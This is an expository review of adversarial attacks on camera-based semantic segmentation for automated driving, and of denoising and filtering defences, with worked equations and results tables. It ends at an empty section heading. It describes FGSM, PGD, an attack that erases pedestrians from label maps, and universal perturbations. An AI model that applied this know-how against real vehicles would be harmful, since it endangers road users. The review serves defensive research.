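# Image denoising and robust segmentation as defences against adversarial perturbations in driving cameras

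## How driving cameras are segmented and how small perturbations break the result

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. Automated vehicles can use it to turn camera frames into a map of what lies ahead. The neural networks that do the labelling are accurate on ordinary frames. Since about 2017, however, researchers have shown that adversarial perturbations, which are small, deliberately computed changes to the pixel values, can make most of the labels wrong while the picture looks almost the same to a person.

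Researchers try to recover the correct labels either by cleaning the image before it reaches the segmentation network or by changing the network itself. They have reported large gains from both kinds of defence, but the value of those gains depends largely on whether the attacker took the defence into account when computing the perturbation.

### From camera frame to driving decision

Light passes through a lens onto a sensor, and an image processor then fills in missing colours (demosaicing), suppresses noise and rounds the values to a fixed number of levels (quantisation). The output is a grid of pixels with three colour values each, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. Khan and Gauch (2025) point out in *Learning to Sense for Driving* that conventional processing is designed for human viewing and loses information.

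The segmentation network maps this grid to another of the same height and width, with a score for every class at every pixel. Each pixel is labelled with its highest-scoring class. *AD-SAM* (2025), a paper on adapting a general-purpose segmentation model to road scenes, describes this labelling as a fundamental component of driving perception because it covers road surface, vehicles, pedestrians and vegetation. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues, 2021) describes a vehicle whose central computer gathers data from camera, radar and lidar (ranging by laser). The vehicle bases its decisions on the combined data. If the network labels a pedestrian's pixels as road, the planning software has one less reason to brake, but whether the car hits the pedestrian depends on the other sensors and the rest of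 the software.

Most segmentation networks consist of an encoder and a decoder. This design goes back to *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Long, Shelhamer and Darrell, 2014), which adapted networks that classify the main object in a photograph. The last layers of such networks accept only one image size and discard position, so Long et al. converted them to convolutions, filters that slide over the image and compute the same weighted sum everywhere. The encoder shrinks the grid step by step as it extracts features, until neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart in the original image. Each of these coarse cells depends on a wide area of the image, 404 by 404 pixels when the encoder is VGG16. The decoder enlarges the coarse grid back to full resolution.

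Enlarging the coarse predictions still left the outlines blurry, so Long and colleagues added skip links, which combine these predictions with features from earlier layers. The deep layers carry information about what is in the image, and the skip links add information from the earlier layers about where it is.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss summed over all pixels, usually the cross-entropy, which is large wherever the network gives the correct class a low probability. The sum also helps an attacker, because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient of the whole frame's loss with respect to every input value.

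### Cityscapes and the two scores

The usual test dataset for road scenes is Cityscapes, which Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) introduced in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*. They mounted a stereo camera behind a windscreen and drove through 50 cities, most of them German, from spring to autumn, avoiding heavy rain and snow. Annotators outlined everything in view by hand in 5,000 frames of 2048 by 1024 pixels, which took more than an hour and a half per frame, including checks. Of these frames, 2,975 are for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. The test labels are not public, so attack studies generally report results on the validation frames.

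Annotators chose among 30 classes, of which 19 count towards the score. They labelled pixels they could not identify as "void", and these are not scored. Two annotators independently labelled the same 30 frames and agreed on 96% of pixels, or 98% with void pixels excluded, so even people do not fully agree on what a perfect result would be.

Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of pixels of true class $i$ that the network labels as class $j$, and let $N$ be the number of classes. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the correct label:

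$$\text{pixel accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i n_{ii}}{\sum_i \sum_j n_{ij}}$$

*Efficient Yet Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2017) advises against using pixel accuracy where one class dominates, and road scenes are such a case. If 99% of a frame is road and 1% is a pedestrian, a network that labels every pixel as road scores 99%.

Mean intersection over union, or mIoU, is harder to satisfy. For each class it divides the correct pixels by all pixels that either belong to the class or received its label, and then it averages over the classes. In the notation of *Recent progress in semantic image segmentation* (2018), with $t_i = \sum_j n_{ij}$ for the number of pixels that truly belong to class $i$:

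$$\text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{n_{ii}}{t_i + \sum_j n_{ji} - n_{ii}}$$

The denominator of IoU is the sum of true positives, false positives and false negatives. In the example, IoU is 99% for road and 0% for pedestrian, so the mIoU is 49.5%.

Researchers usually compute mIoU by pooling pixel counts over the whole dataset before dividing. Cordts and colleagues warned that this favours objects that cover a large area, so a nearby pedestrian counts for far more than a distant one. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) also computes the score for each image and averages the results, because attackers target individual images and pooling can hide the damage. Because all 19 Cityscapes classes have equal weight, an attack that erases every pedestrian and leaves all other labels unchanged can reduce the pedestrian class's contribution to mIoU by at most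 100/19, or about 5.3 points.

### A perturbation within a budget

Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for the true labels, $\theta$ for the network's weights and $L$ for the loss. An attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that does the most damage while no single value moves by more than ε:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_k| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every colour value } k$$

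*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this formulation the common framework for attacks and defences. The attacker solves the maximisation, and a defender who retrains the network looks for weights that keep the maximum small.

The number ε is the perturbation budget. Some papers give it in grey levels, from 0 to 255, and others rescale the image to run from 0 to 1. The most common budget is 8 levels, or 8/255 (about 0.031) on the rescaled image, which allows a colour value of 120 to end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Values near the ends of the scale have less room, because a perturbed image must still be valid. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, attack programs clip the result to the range from 0 to 255, so a value of 3 can fall only to 0 but can rise to 11.

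People may be able to notice perturbations that are described as imperceptible. Bär and colleagues call a perturbation of 8 levels mostly imperceptible. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) tested budgets from 0.25 to 32 levels in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*. They judged that perturbations become visible from about 4 levels, that a careful viewer can see them on a screen at 8, and that they are conspicuous at 32.

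*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation, using only a weighted sum, for how a change of 3% of the scale can overturn a label. If a unit adds up $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, and every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by $\varepsilon m n$. The total effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same strength changes the sum much less because its contributions mostly cancel.

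Segmentation networks have many inputs. One coarse cell in the VGG16 version of Long and colleagues' network depends on 404 × 404 × 3 values, or about 490,000, and a full Cityscapes frame has 6.3 million. These networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers keep networks close to linear because that makes them easier to train.

### One gradient step, or many

The same reasoning gives an attack. For a small change, the loss is approximately

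$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_k \delta_k\, g_k, \qquad g = \nabla_x L$$

where $g$ is the gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as each colour value rises. Each term $\delta_k g_k$ can be at most $\varepsilon |g_k|$, and it reaches that maximum when $\delta_k$ has size ε and the same sign as $g_k$. The best perturbation under the approximation is therefore

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

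Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It requires one forward and one backward pass, and it changes every value with a non-zero gradient by the maximum amount allowed.

The approximation gets worse as ε grows, because the gradient at the original image says little about the loss several levels away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

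$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The projection Π moves any value outside the allowed interval, from $x_k - \varepsilon$ to $x_k + \varepsilon$, to the nearest end of that interval. The method is called descent, although the attacker increases the loss, because it descends the negative of the loss. Many versions begin at a random point within the budget and repeat the search from several starting points.

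Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several small images and found that the final losses were close together. They took this as evidence for their conjecture that PGD finds about the worst perturbation that any method using only gradients can find, which they tested on the classification of small images. In a street scene, the loss sums over some two million pixels, and steps that target pixels already misclassified gain nothing, so researchers later designed attack losses for segmentation.

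Any attack yields one perturbation, and a worse one may exist. The mIoU measured under attack is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case mIoU, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the weights and gradients of the target network. In a transfer attack, an attacker without that access computes the perturbation on a different network and applies it to the target.

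An attack weakens considerably when the attacker lacks access to the target network. Arnab and colleagues attacked networks on Pascal VOC, a set of internet photographs, with an iterative attack at ε = 8. A perturbation computed on FCN8 itself left FCN8 with 15.2% of its clean score, while one computed on Deeplab v2 left it with 84.9%. One-step perturbations transferred better and left FCN8 with 65.8%.

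A fixed attack does not take the defence into account, while an adaptive attack uses full knowledge of the defence to try to defeat it. An attack is both white-box and fixed when the attacker computes the perturbation using the exact weights of the segmentation network but leaves out the filter that later processes the image. Many favourable results for denoisers come from tests of this kind.

Arnab and colleagues showed early on that a defence that works against a fixed attack can be much less effective against an attack designed to counter it. They applied simple randomised transformations to Deeplab v2's input, including JPEG compression, blurring, colour jitter and conversion to grey. Each one raised the score considerably against a fixed attack. They then adapted the attack by averaging the gradient over ten random draws of the transformation. Because JPEG compression has no usable gradient,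 they computed the backward pass as if compression left the image unchanged. Against this adaptive attack, compression and blurring helped only marginally, and jitter and grey conversion did not help at all. They cited Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public.

### The damage to ICNet

Bär and colleagues, from the Technical University of Braunschweig and Volkswagen, demonstrated the problem on ICNet, a network fast enough for a car. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2017) presented ICNet in *ICNet for Real-Time Semantic Segmentation on High-Resolution Images*. It processes the frame at several resolutions in parallel, passing the large versions through only a few layers to save computation, and the decoder merges the branches. The implementation that Bär and colleagues used reached 67.26% mIoU on the Cityscapes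 validation frames and ran at 19 to 26 frames per second on the graphics cards of the time.

They attacked the network with the iterative least-likely-class method, a variant of PGD. The attacker finds the class with the lowest predicted probability and takes steps that reduce the loss for that class, so the gradient term is subtracted rather than added. This needs no true labels, which are unavailable for live camera frames. With steps of one grey level and ε = 8, the label map of their example street broke down into wrong classes, though the image looked nearly unchanged.

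Bär and colleagues also plotted the mIoU under attack, as a fraction of the clean mIoU, against ε. The curve falls as the budget grows, and it falls further for the one-step version of the attack than for the iterative one. Arnab and colleagues had earlier printed figures for both attacks on ICNet, with the frames at half resolution, which explains at least part of the lower clean score:

| ε (grey levels) | mIoU, iterative attack (%) | mIoU, one-step attack (%) |
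|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| 0.25 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| 0.5 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| 2 | 22.4 | 25.1 |
| 4 | 14.5 | 13.4 |
| 8 | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| 32 | 5.5 | 0.8 |

Most of the loss occurs at small perturbation sizes. A change of one grey level, the smallest that an ordinary image file can store, removes about 40% of the score. (The rows below 1 are of theoretical interest, since rounding to whole numbers would usually erase such perturbations.) At 8 levels, the iterative attack reduces the score to 8.9%. This is no better than the roughly 10% that Cordts and colleagues measured for a fixed label map, which ignores the camera image and assigns each position its most frequent class in the training data.

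The one-step column shows limits of the iterative attack as well as weaknesses in the network. Both attacks have the same perturbation budget, so where the iterative attack did less damage than the one-step attack, it missed more damaging perturbations within that budget. Arnab and colleagues suspected that a peculiarity of Cityscapes was the cause. The settings may have contributed, because at ε = 8 the iterative attack takes ten steps of one level each, and a pixel value needs eight of them to reach the edge of the budget.

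Two further attacks in the same article matter more for a moving car. One uses a method from *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) to build a plausible false target by giving every pedestrian pixel the label of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel. At ε = 10, the attack removed the pedestrians from the label map and left the rest of the street in place. It also works for cars. Bär and colleagues measured an average mIoU of 57.6% under this attack, down from 67.3%, a drop that looks small given that the attack removes pedestrians from the label map.

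The other is a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every frame. For the version that Bär and colleagues tried, the attacker needs access to the network but no camera images, because the attacker only searches for a pattern that produces large activations in all layers. It cut the mIoU to 4.6%, also at ε = 10.

ICNet dates from 2017, and newer architectures have not removed the weakness. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports tests of 76 trained segmentation models, including recent transformer networks, against PGD and two variants made for segmentation, each run for 20 steps. At 8/255 almost all the models failed completely, and the scores on Cityscapes were too close to zero for a meaningful comparison of the models' robustness.

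### Where the perturbation gets in

All these experiments add numbers to a stored image. On the road, an attacker needs a way to do the same.

An attacker can perturb images inside the vehicle, between the camera and the segmentation network, but this requires access to the car's software or data links. Another option is to tamper with images that vehicles share. Bär and colleagues identify cooperative perception, in which cars and servers exchange sensor data by radio to see around obstacles, as particularly vulnerable because an attacker could send perturbed images to every vehicle in range. The remaining option is to alter the scene itself. *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* argues that driving research should pay more attention to physical objects such as billboards and printed patches, since an attacker can place them without access to the vehicle.

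The small-perturbation model describes an attacker who can write pixel values, so it fits attacks on the data path inside the vehicle and on the shared images, but not attacks placed in the scene. A billboard can change only the part of the frame it covers, but its changes there are not limited to 8 grey levels. Its pattern must also remain effective through the lens, at changing distances and after the camera's processing. Adversarial patches therefore need a different model and different tests.

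Time is one difficulty even for digital attacks. Ten gradient steps take ten forward and ten backward passes. At ICNet's 19 frames per second, the forward passes alone would take more than half a second, during which the camera delivers many new frames. A universal perturbation avoids this delay because the attacker computes it once in advance.

The attacker's motive is also in question. Someone who can rewrite every pixel could replace the frame with a picture of an empty road, and would have a reason to stay within 8 levels only if a person or a monitoring program were checking the images. The 8-level budget is perhaps best understood as a conveniently defined stress test, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* uses it as a stand-in for the worst case. Passing the test is a necessary condition for robustness, so a network that fails within 8 levels offers no assurance about larger or stranger changes.

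### Two places for a defence

Bär and colleagues sort defences by what they modify. A model-agnostic defence works on the image and leaves the segmentation network as it was. The vehicle then computes

$$\text{segment}(\text{denoise}(x))$$

where "denoise" may be a simple filter, a trained network or a generative model. Its appeal is practical, since an engineer can put it in front of an existing network without retraining anything. A model-specific defence replaces the network with a changed one,

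$$\text{segment}'(x)$$

whose architecture or training makes its labels less sensitive to small changes in $x$. This requires retraining or redesign, and the result protects only that network.

The two forms also differ in what a standard test measures. A white-box attack on segment′ uses the gradient of the defended network, so it automatically accounts for the defence. With a denoiser, the tester has to choose between a fixed attack, which uses the gradient of "segment" alone, and an adaptive attack, which uses the gradient of the denoiser and "segment" combined.

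## Denoising networks tested on attacks made without them

The easiest way to test a denoiser is to leave it out while computing the attack. The tester perturbs the image using the gradient of the segmentation network alone,

$$\delta^* \approx \arg\max_{|\delta_k| \le \varepsilon} L(\text{segment}(x+\delta),\, y)$$

and then scores the labels of the cleaned image, segment(denoise(x + δ*)). Papers often call this a white-box attack, but with respect to the denoiser it is a fixed one. Several groups reported encouraging results from tests of this kind between 2019 and 2022.

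How encouraging they are depends partly on the arithmetic. Authors often divide the defended score by the clean score, which flatters a denoiser when the attack was mild. A stricter figure is the share of the lost score that the denoiser brings back:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{defended} - \text{attacked}}{\text{clean} - \text{attacked}}$$

If an attack cuts a network's score from 80% to 40% and a denoiser raises it to 44%, the defended score is 55% of the clean score, but the denoiser has recovered only a tenth of the loss.

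In *Countering Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Denoising Techniques*, Kloukiniotis, Papandreou and colleagues (2022) sort defences for road scenes by whether they modify the data, add extra models, or modify the scene-analysis models themselves. They concentrate on data modification, which few earlier surveys had covered, and divide it into supervised and unsupervised methods. They also released CarlaScenes, a dataset made with the driving simulator CARLA, and used it to compare supervised networks built for general image restoration with networks built to remove adversarial noise. The two kinds of network differ little, since DAPAS and DriveGuard, two denoisers of this period, were both trained on random corruption without any computed attacks.

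### An autoencoder trained on random noise

An autoencoder compresses an image into a coarser representation and rebuilds the image from it. In *DAPAS*, Cho, Jun and colleagues (2019) trained one to remove noise from photographs and placed it in front of an unchanged segmentation network.

The encoder has five convolutional layers. Each moves its filters two pixels at a time (a stride of two), which halves the height and width, so after five layers the grid is 32 times coarser than the image in each direction. Five deconvolution layers then restore the original height and width, each doubling both. A deconvolution spreads each value over a small patch of a larger grid, using learned weights.

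As in segmentation networks, skip connections add the encoder's features to the decoder's features at the same resolution. None starts from the input image, because such a connection would carry the noise straight to the output. The layers use the exponential linear unit (ELU), which leaves positive values unchanged and maps a negative value $z$ to $e^z - 1$, where the more common ReLU would output zero. A final sigmoid keeps every output between 0 and 1, the range of the rescaled pixel values.

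Cho and colleagues trained the network on 1,464 photographs from Pascal VOC, sometimes adding random noise and sometimes not. The clean inputs matter because a denoiser in use has no way of knowing which images an attacker has touched, and it must leave the others alone. They trained three versions on three kinds of noise:

- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.004, about one grey level
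- uniform noise between −0.035 and 0.035, about nine levels either way
- bimodal noise, a mixture of two Gaussians centred on −0.024 and 0.024 (about six levels), each with a standard deviation of 0.004

The bimodal noise imitates a sign-gradient attack. The fast gradient sign method changes every colour value by exactly +ε or −ε, so a histogram of the perturbation has two spikes. Bimodal noise has narrow peaks in roughly the same places, while Gaussian noise is concentrated around zero and uniform noise fills the whole interval. But bimodal noise resembles the attack only in its histogram, because its signs are independent from one pixel to the next. An attack uses the gradient to set the signs, and the resulting pattern across pixels causes the damage.

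The choice of noise made little difference. At ε = 0.032, or about 8 grey levels, the three versions scored 43.3%, 42.7% and 43.4% mIoU against the one-step attack, in the order of the list. Against the iterated attack they scored 53.3%, 50.2% and 53.9%. Gaussian noise of a single grey level prepared the network almost as well as noise designed to look like the attack. This suggests that the autoencoder mostly learned to smooth fine texture and little about attacks specifically.

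### Why the stronger attack was easier to remove

Cho and colleagues ran their tests on DeepLabV3+, a widely used segmentation network, using the Pascal VOC validation photographs rather than street scenes. On clean images, the autoencoder lowered the mIoU from 78.4% to 76.4%, and the bimodal version lowered it to 76.3%. The table gives the percentage mIoU under attack with the bimodal version as the defence.

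| ε | One-step, undefended | One-step, defended | Iterated, undefended | Iterated, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.9 | 69.8 | 50.9 | 69.8 |
| 0.002 | 44.6 | 64.9 | 34.5 | 64.8 |
| 0.004 | 40.2 | 58.6 | 24.9 | 61.7 |
| 0.008 | 37.6 | 52.0 | 19.0 | 59.7 |
| 0.016 | 37.1 | 46.7 | 15.3 | 58.3 |
| 0.032 | 38.0 | 43.4 | 10.3 | 53.9 |

At the largest perturbation budget, the iterated attack damages the undefended network far more than the one-step attack does, but the defended network performs better against the iterated attack. The defence recovers 64% of the loss from the iterated attack and only 13% of the loss from the one-step attack.

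Most of the puzzle disappears once one works out how far the iterated attack actually moved the pixels. Cho and colleagues used steps of 0.25 grey levels, and their rule for the number of steps gives about ten at ε = 0.032. Ten such steps can change a value by at most 2.5 levels, although the budget allows 8. The one-step attack uses the full 8. (At ε = 0.001 the rule gives a single step of a quarter of a level, so the two attacks coincide, and the first row of the table duly shows identical scores.)

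Compared fairly, at equal size, the two attacks are about equally harmful after denoising. At ε = 0.008, the one-step attack moves each value by 2 levels and leaves the defended network at 52.0%, while the iterated attack, at 2.5 levels, leaves it at 53.9%. At about 1 level, the network is at 58.6% under the one-step attack and 59.7% under the iterated attack at ε = 0.008.

The two results are far apart before denoising, at 37.6% against 10.3% in the larger pair, so the autoencoder removes nearly everything the attacker gained by iterating. Similarly, Arnab and colleagues found that iterated perturbations weakened more than one-step perturbations when transferred to another network. Repeated gradient steps tune the perturbation closely to one network's exact input, so a slight change to that input leaves roughly the effect of a cruder perturbation of the same size.

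This result is encouraging for defence against a fixed attack, but the test may overstate how well the denoiser works. The iterated attack hurt the bare network more than the one-step attack did, but it was easier for the denoiser to handle because it used less than a third of the 8-level budget. If it had used all 8 levels, the defended score might have been closer to the 43.4% in the one-step column.

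### Pixel error and structural similarity

In *DriveGuard*, Papachristodoulou, Kyrkou and Theocharides applied the idea to driving and examined what a denoiser should learn to minimise. Their autoencoder has four encoding and four decoding layers. To keep it light enough to run in a car, they used separable convolutions, which filter each channel separately and then mix the channels with a 1 × 1 filter. With 64 channels in and out, this reduces the number of weights in a 3 × 3 convolution from 36,864 to 4,672.

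The full version also uses the previous camera frame. A second branch encodes that frame through two layers, and the third layer receives the features of both frames together. The skip connection from the first layer carries features from the current frame only, so that outlines match the objects' current positions.

The usual training loss for a denoiser is the mean squared error between the restored image and the original, averaged over pixels. It treats every pixel separately. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows of the two images $I$ and $K$ by their means μ, their variances σ² and their covariance $\sigma_{IK}$:

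$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_I\mu_K + c_1)(2\sigma_{IK} + c_2)}{(\mu_I^2+\mu_K^2+c_1)(\sigma_I^2+\sigma_K^2+c_2)}$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by very small numbers. Identical windows score 1. A window whose brightness is right but whose edges have gone scores low, because the covariance falls. Papachristodoulou and colleagues combined the two measures:

$$L = L_{\text{MSE}} + 0.1\,(1 - L_{\text{SSIM}})$$

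They measured the effect on DeepLabv3, trained on Cityscapes, using simulated CARLA streets in varied weather. These are the averages over five noise levels, from clean to extreme:

| Method | Pixel accuracy (%) | IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Median filter | 52.8 | 24.8 |
| Bilateral filter | 54.5 | 19.9 |
| Plain autoencoder, squared error | 52.9 | 20.2 |
| With skip connections, squared error | 57.1 | 24.3 |
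| With skip connections, SSIM | 61.2 | 25.7 |
| With skip connections, both losses | 61.5 | 26.3 |
| With previous frame, both losses | 67.9 | 30.2 |

The plain autoencoder did no better than a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Squared error preserved clean images better and SSIM worked better under heavy noise, so combining them worked best. Adding the previous frame gave the largest gain and let the network redraw road markings covered by a blank region, which none of the single-frame versions could do.

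Papachristodoulou and colleagues test DriveGuard on six corruptions that they call attacks, none of which is optimised against a network. Four are standard random noise: Gaussian, speckle (noise proportional to brightness), salt-and-pepper (random dark and bright pixels) and Poisson. The other two are lines and blank regions at random positions. They chose these because, they argue, an intruder needs no knowledge of the perception software to apply them, and computed perturbations may not carry over to real driving. This is a reasonable threat to study, but random noise harms a network far less than a computed perturbation of the same strength. DriveGuard's scores are therefore evidence about dirty or sabotaged cameras, but provide little evidence about adversarial perturbations. Using the previous frame might not help against a universal perturbation either, because the same pattern is added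 to both frames.

Training a denoiser on pixel error has a further problem. A perturbation that moves every value by 8 levels has a mean squared error of (8/255)², or 0.00098, while the best DriveGuard network left an average error of 0.00159. By this measure, an image with its adversarial perturbation intact is closer to the original than DriveGuard's average output. Minimising pixel error therefore does little to train the denoiser to remove the pattern that fools the segmentation network.

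Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* that the layers of the network behind the denoiser can amplify a small residue of the perturbation. They point to an older remedy from image classification, the high-level representation guided denoiser. Its training loss compares the classifier's internal features for the clean and denoised images, so it penalises the differences the classifier would react to.

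### Filtering by frequency

A defence can also use knowledge of the perturbation without a trained network. In *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*, Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020) used a classical signal-processing filter and tested it on Cityscapes against computed attacks.

The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves with different spacings and directions. Let $X$ be the amplitude of one such wave in the clean image and $R$ its amplitude in the perturbation, so that the attacked image contains $X + R$. The filter multiplies each wave by a factor $G$ between 0 and 1. If image and perturbation are uncorrelated, the expected squared error for that wave is

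$$(1-G)^2|X|^2 + G^2|R|^2$$

The left-hand term is picture content that the filter removes by mistake, and the right-hand term is perturbation that it lets through. Minimising the sum over $G$ gives the Wiener filter:

$$G = \frac{|X|^2}{|X|^2 + |R|^2}$$

A wave keeps 90% of its amplitude if it has nine times as much power in the picture as in the perturbation, and half if the two powers are equal.

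In a car, nobody knows $X$ and $R$ separately, so Kapoor and colleagues computed $G$ on training images they had attacked themselves. They averaged it over the images and then over several kinds of attack. This average is useful only if perturbations for different images have their power in the same waves.

Kapoor and colleagues found that the spectrum of the perturbation on ICNet showed a regular grid of bright spots for every kind of attack. The grid barely changed when they varied ε from 5 to 20 levels or the number of steps from 10 to 50. On an FCN, the design of Long and colleagues, they found a box shape instead. The pattern therefore depends on the network. ICNet resizes its feature grids by interpolation at six places, and the gradient passes back through all of them to reach the input. Interpolation weights pixels unevenly at regular intervals, which leaves a periodic trace. When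 Kapoor and colleagues replaced the interpolation with smoother methods, the grid of bright spots faded.

Averaged over all attacks on the Cityscapes validation frames, the combined filter raised ICNet's mIoU by about 6 points and the FCN's by about 3. On clean frames, it lowered mIoU by 0.5 points. A filter computed from only one of these attacks, a sign-gradient method with momentum, produced larger gains of 8 and 3.4 points. The filters also helped against a perturbation with a different type of constraint, a limit on its total energy.

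An average gain of 6 to 8 points is useful, but it is too small to make up for the damage these attacks can do. One of the attack methods in the average is the universal perturbation that reduced ICNet to 4.6% in tests by Bär and colleagues.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested simpler filters on the same attacks. Non-local means, which averages similar patches, gained 5.8 points on ICNet and 0.6 on the FCN. JPEG compression, JPEG2000, median filtering and reducing the colour depth to five bits gained very little. By contrast, Zhu, Adepu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigations on Scene Segmentation of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested five defences that had worked for image classifiers and found that JPEG compression and low-pass filtering performed well for driving scenes. The strength of the compression may explain some of the difference, since Kapoor and colleagues used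 a quality setting of 90, which discards little of the image.

In the Wiener experiments, the defenders built the filter from perturbations made to attack the network they were protecting, but in the main tests the attacker did not know about the filter. An attacker who did could try to shift the perturbation into frequencies that the filter passes.

### Rebuilding the image from patches

Bär and colleagues tested two filters that work on patches, again on ICNet and Cityscapes. Non-local means replaces each pixel $x_i$ with a weighted average of other pixels,

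$$x_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad w_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|P_i - P_j\|^2}{h^2}\right)$$

where $P_i$ is the patch around pixel $i$ and $h$ sets the strength. A pixel gets a large weight if its surroundings look like those of pixel $i$. Averaging pixels from different places breaks up the local arrangement of the perturbation and keeps edges better than plain blurring does. They used patches of 7 × 7 pixels and searched a window of 9 × 9.

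Image quilting cuts the frame into small patches and replaces each with its nearest match from a library of clean patches, so none of the original pixels remain. Bär and colleagues filled the library with a million 5 × 5 patches from the Cityscapes training frames.

Quilting and non-local means were both tested against the attack that removes pedestrians or cars from the label map and against the universal perturbation. Quilting restored the missing pedestrians and cars more precisely, while non-local means did better against the universal perturbation on average over the validation frames. Applying both filters together gave the best result on each attack, with little tuning of the settings.

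Both methods require a lot of computation. On a full Cityscapes frame, non-local means with these settings makes about 170 million patch comparisons. Quilting must find the nearest of a million patches for each of some 84,000 positions, even if the patches do not overlap. Bär and colleagues also noted that other researchers had already circumvented defences of this type by approximating the defences' gradients. They concluded that today's networks would be to some extent unsuitable for safety-critical driving if their only protection were model-agnostic filters without formal certification.

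### Driving denoisers of 2025 and 2026

The closest recent counterpart to these tests uses lidar. Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*, worked with range images, in which each pixel holds a distance measured by laser. They computed a PGD attack on the segmentation network and then cleaned the result with a small network that looks for the range image $Y$ minimising

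$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|Y_{\text{attacked}} - Y\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(Y) + \mu\,\|\nabla_h Y\|^2$$

The terms favour an answer that stays near the input, looks like a real range image according to a learned measure $\mathcal{R}$, and varies smoothly along each row. An optimiser would repeat two simple updates until the answer stops changing. Gkillas and colleagues instead fixed the number of rounds at five and trained the updates as layers of a network.

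On a campus dataset called SemanticPOSS, the team's strongest attack cut the IoU from 52.7% to 34.4%, and the denoiser brought it back to 45.1%, recovering 58% of the loss. A denoiser based on a generative adversarial network reached 43.8%, and retraining the segmentation network on attacked data reached 43.2%. The best denoiser has about 50,000 parameters, against 4 million in the segmentation network, and the team ran it on a demonstration vehicle with an embedded automotive computer. A small denoiser can still undo more than half the damage from an attack made without it, so the fixed-attack results of 2019 to 2022 were not just a product of older networks.

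Results on cameras are weaker. Song and colleagues put an autoencoder in front of YOLOv5, a network that draws boxes around objects, and tested it on photographs of vehicles. They perturbed the photographs with Perlin noise, a smooth random texture from computer graphics that is made without gradients. The noise reduced average precision from 0.289 to 0.164, and the autoencoder raised it to 0.170, recovering about 5% of the loss. Under a stricter standard for placing the boxes, precision fell from 0.168 to 0.160, which Song and colleagues attribute to lost detail.

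This is unsurprising given the autoencoder's design. Song and colleagues trained it only on clean images, so it was never trained to remove anything. Its inner representation, 32 channels at half resolution, holds more than twice as many numbers as the image, so it doesn't have to discard the noise. They acknowledge that they did not test gradient-based attacks or an attacker who knows about the autoencoder.

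Traffic signs are an easier case because the network names one object instead of labelling a scene. But Martinović, Mateo Sanguino and colleagues (2025), in *One Possible Path Towards a More Robust Task of Traffic Sign Classification*, report that autoencoders only partly recovered the accuracy lost to one-step and PGD attacks. They focus more on using autoencoders to detect attacks. An autoencoder trained only on clean signs reconstructs manipulated signs poorly, so a large reconstruction error indicates an attack. A second version, which works on features, detected every attack under critical conditions but also raised many false alarms.

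*UDA-Restoration* (Bibi and Kamal, 2026) continues DriveGuard's approach to ordinary corruption. It restores driving images degraded by rain, fog, snow, blur, glare and sensor noise, but includes no adversarial attack. A diffusion model guides the training, which lets the restoration network learn from real bad-weather images that have no clean counterpart. The restored images reach a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 31.63 decibels, the same as the best network trained on matched pairs of clean and degraded images. That is a typical error of nearly 7 grey levels, so even a good modern restoration differs from the original by almost as much as an 8-level perturbation does.

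Bibi and Kamal also argue that better restoration improves segmentation. In their table, the mIoU of a U-Net, a common segmentation network, falls from 64.9% on clean images to 49.7% with blur and 52.6% in fog. The table does not include scores for the same U-Net after restoration, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

### What a fixed attack can measure

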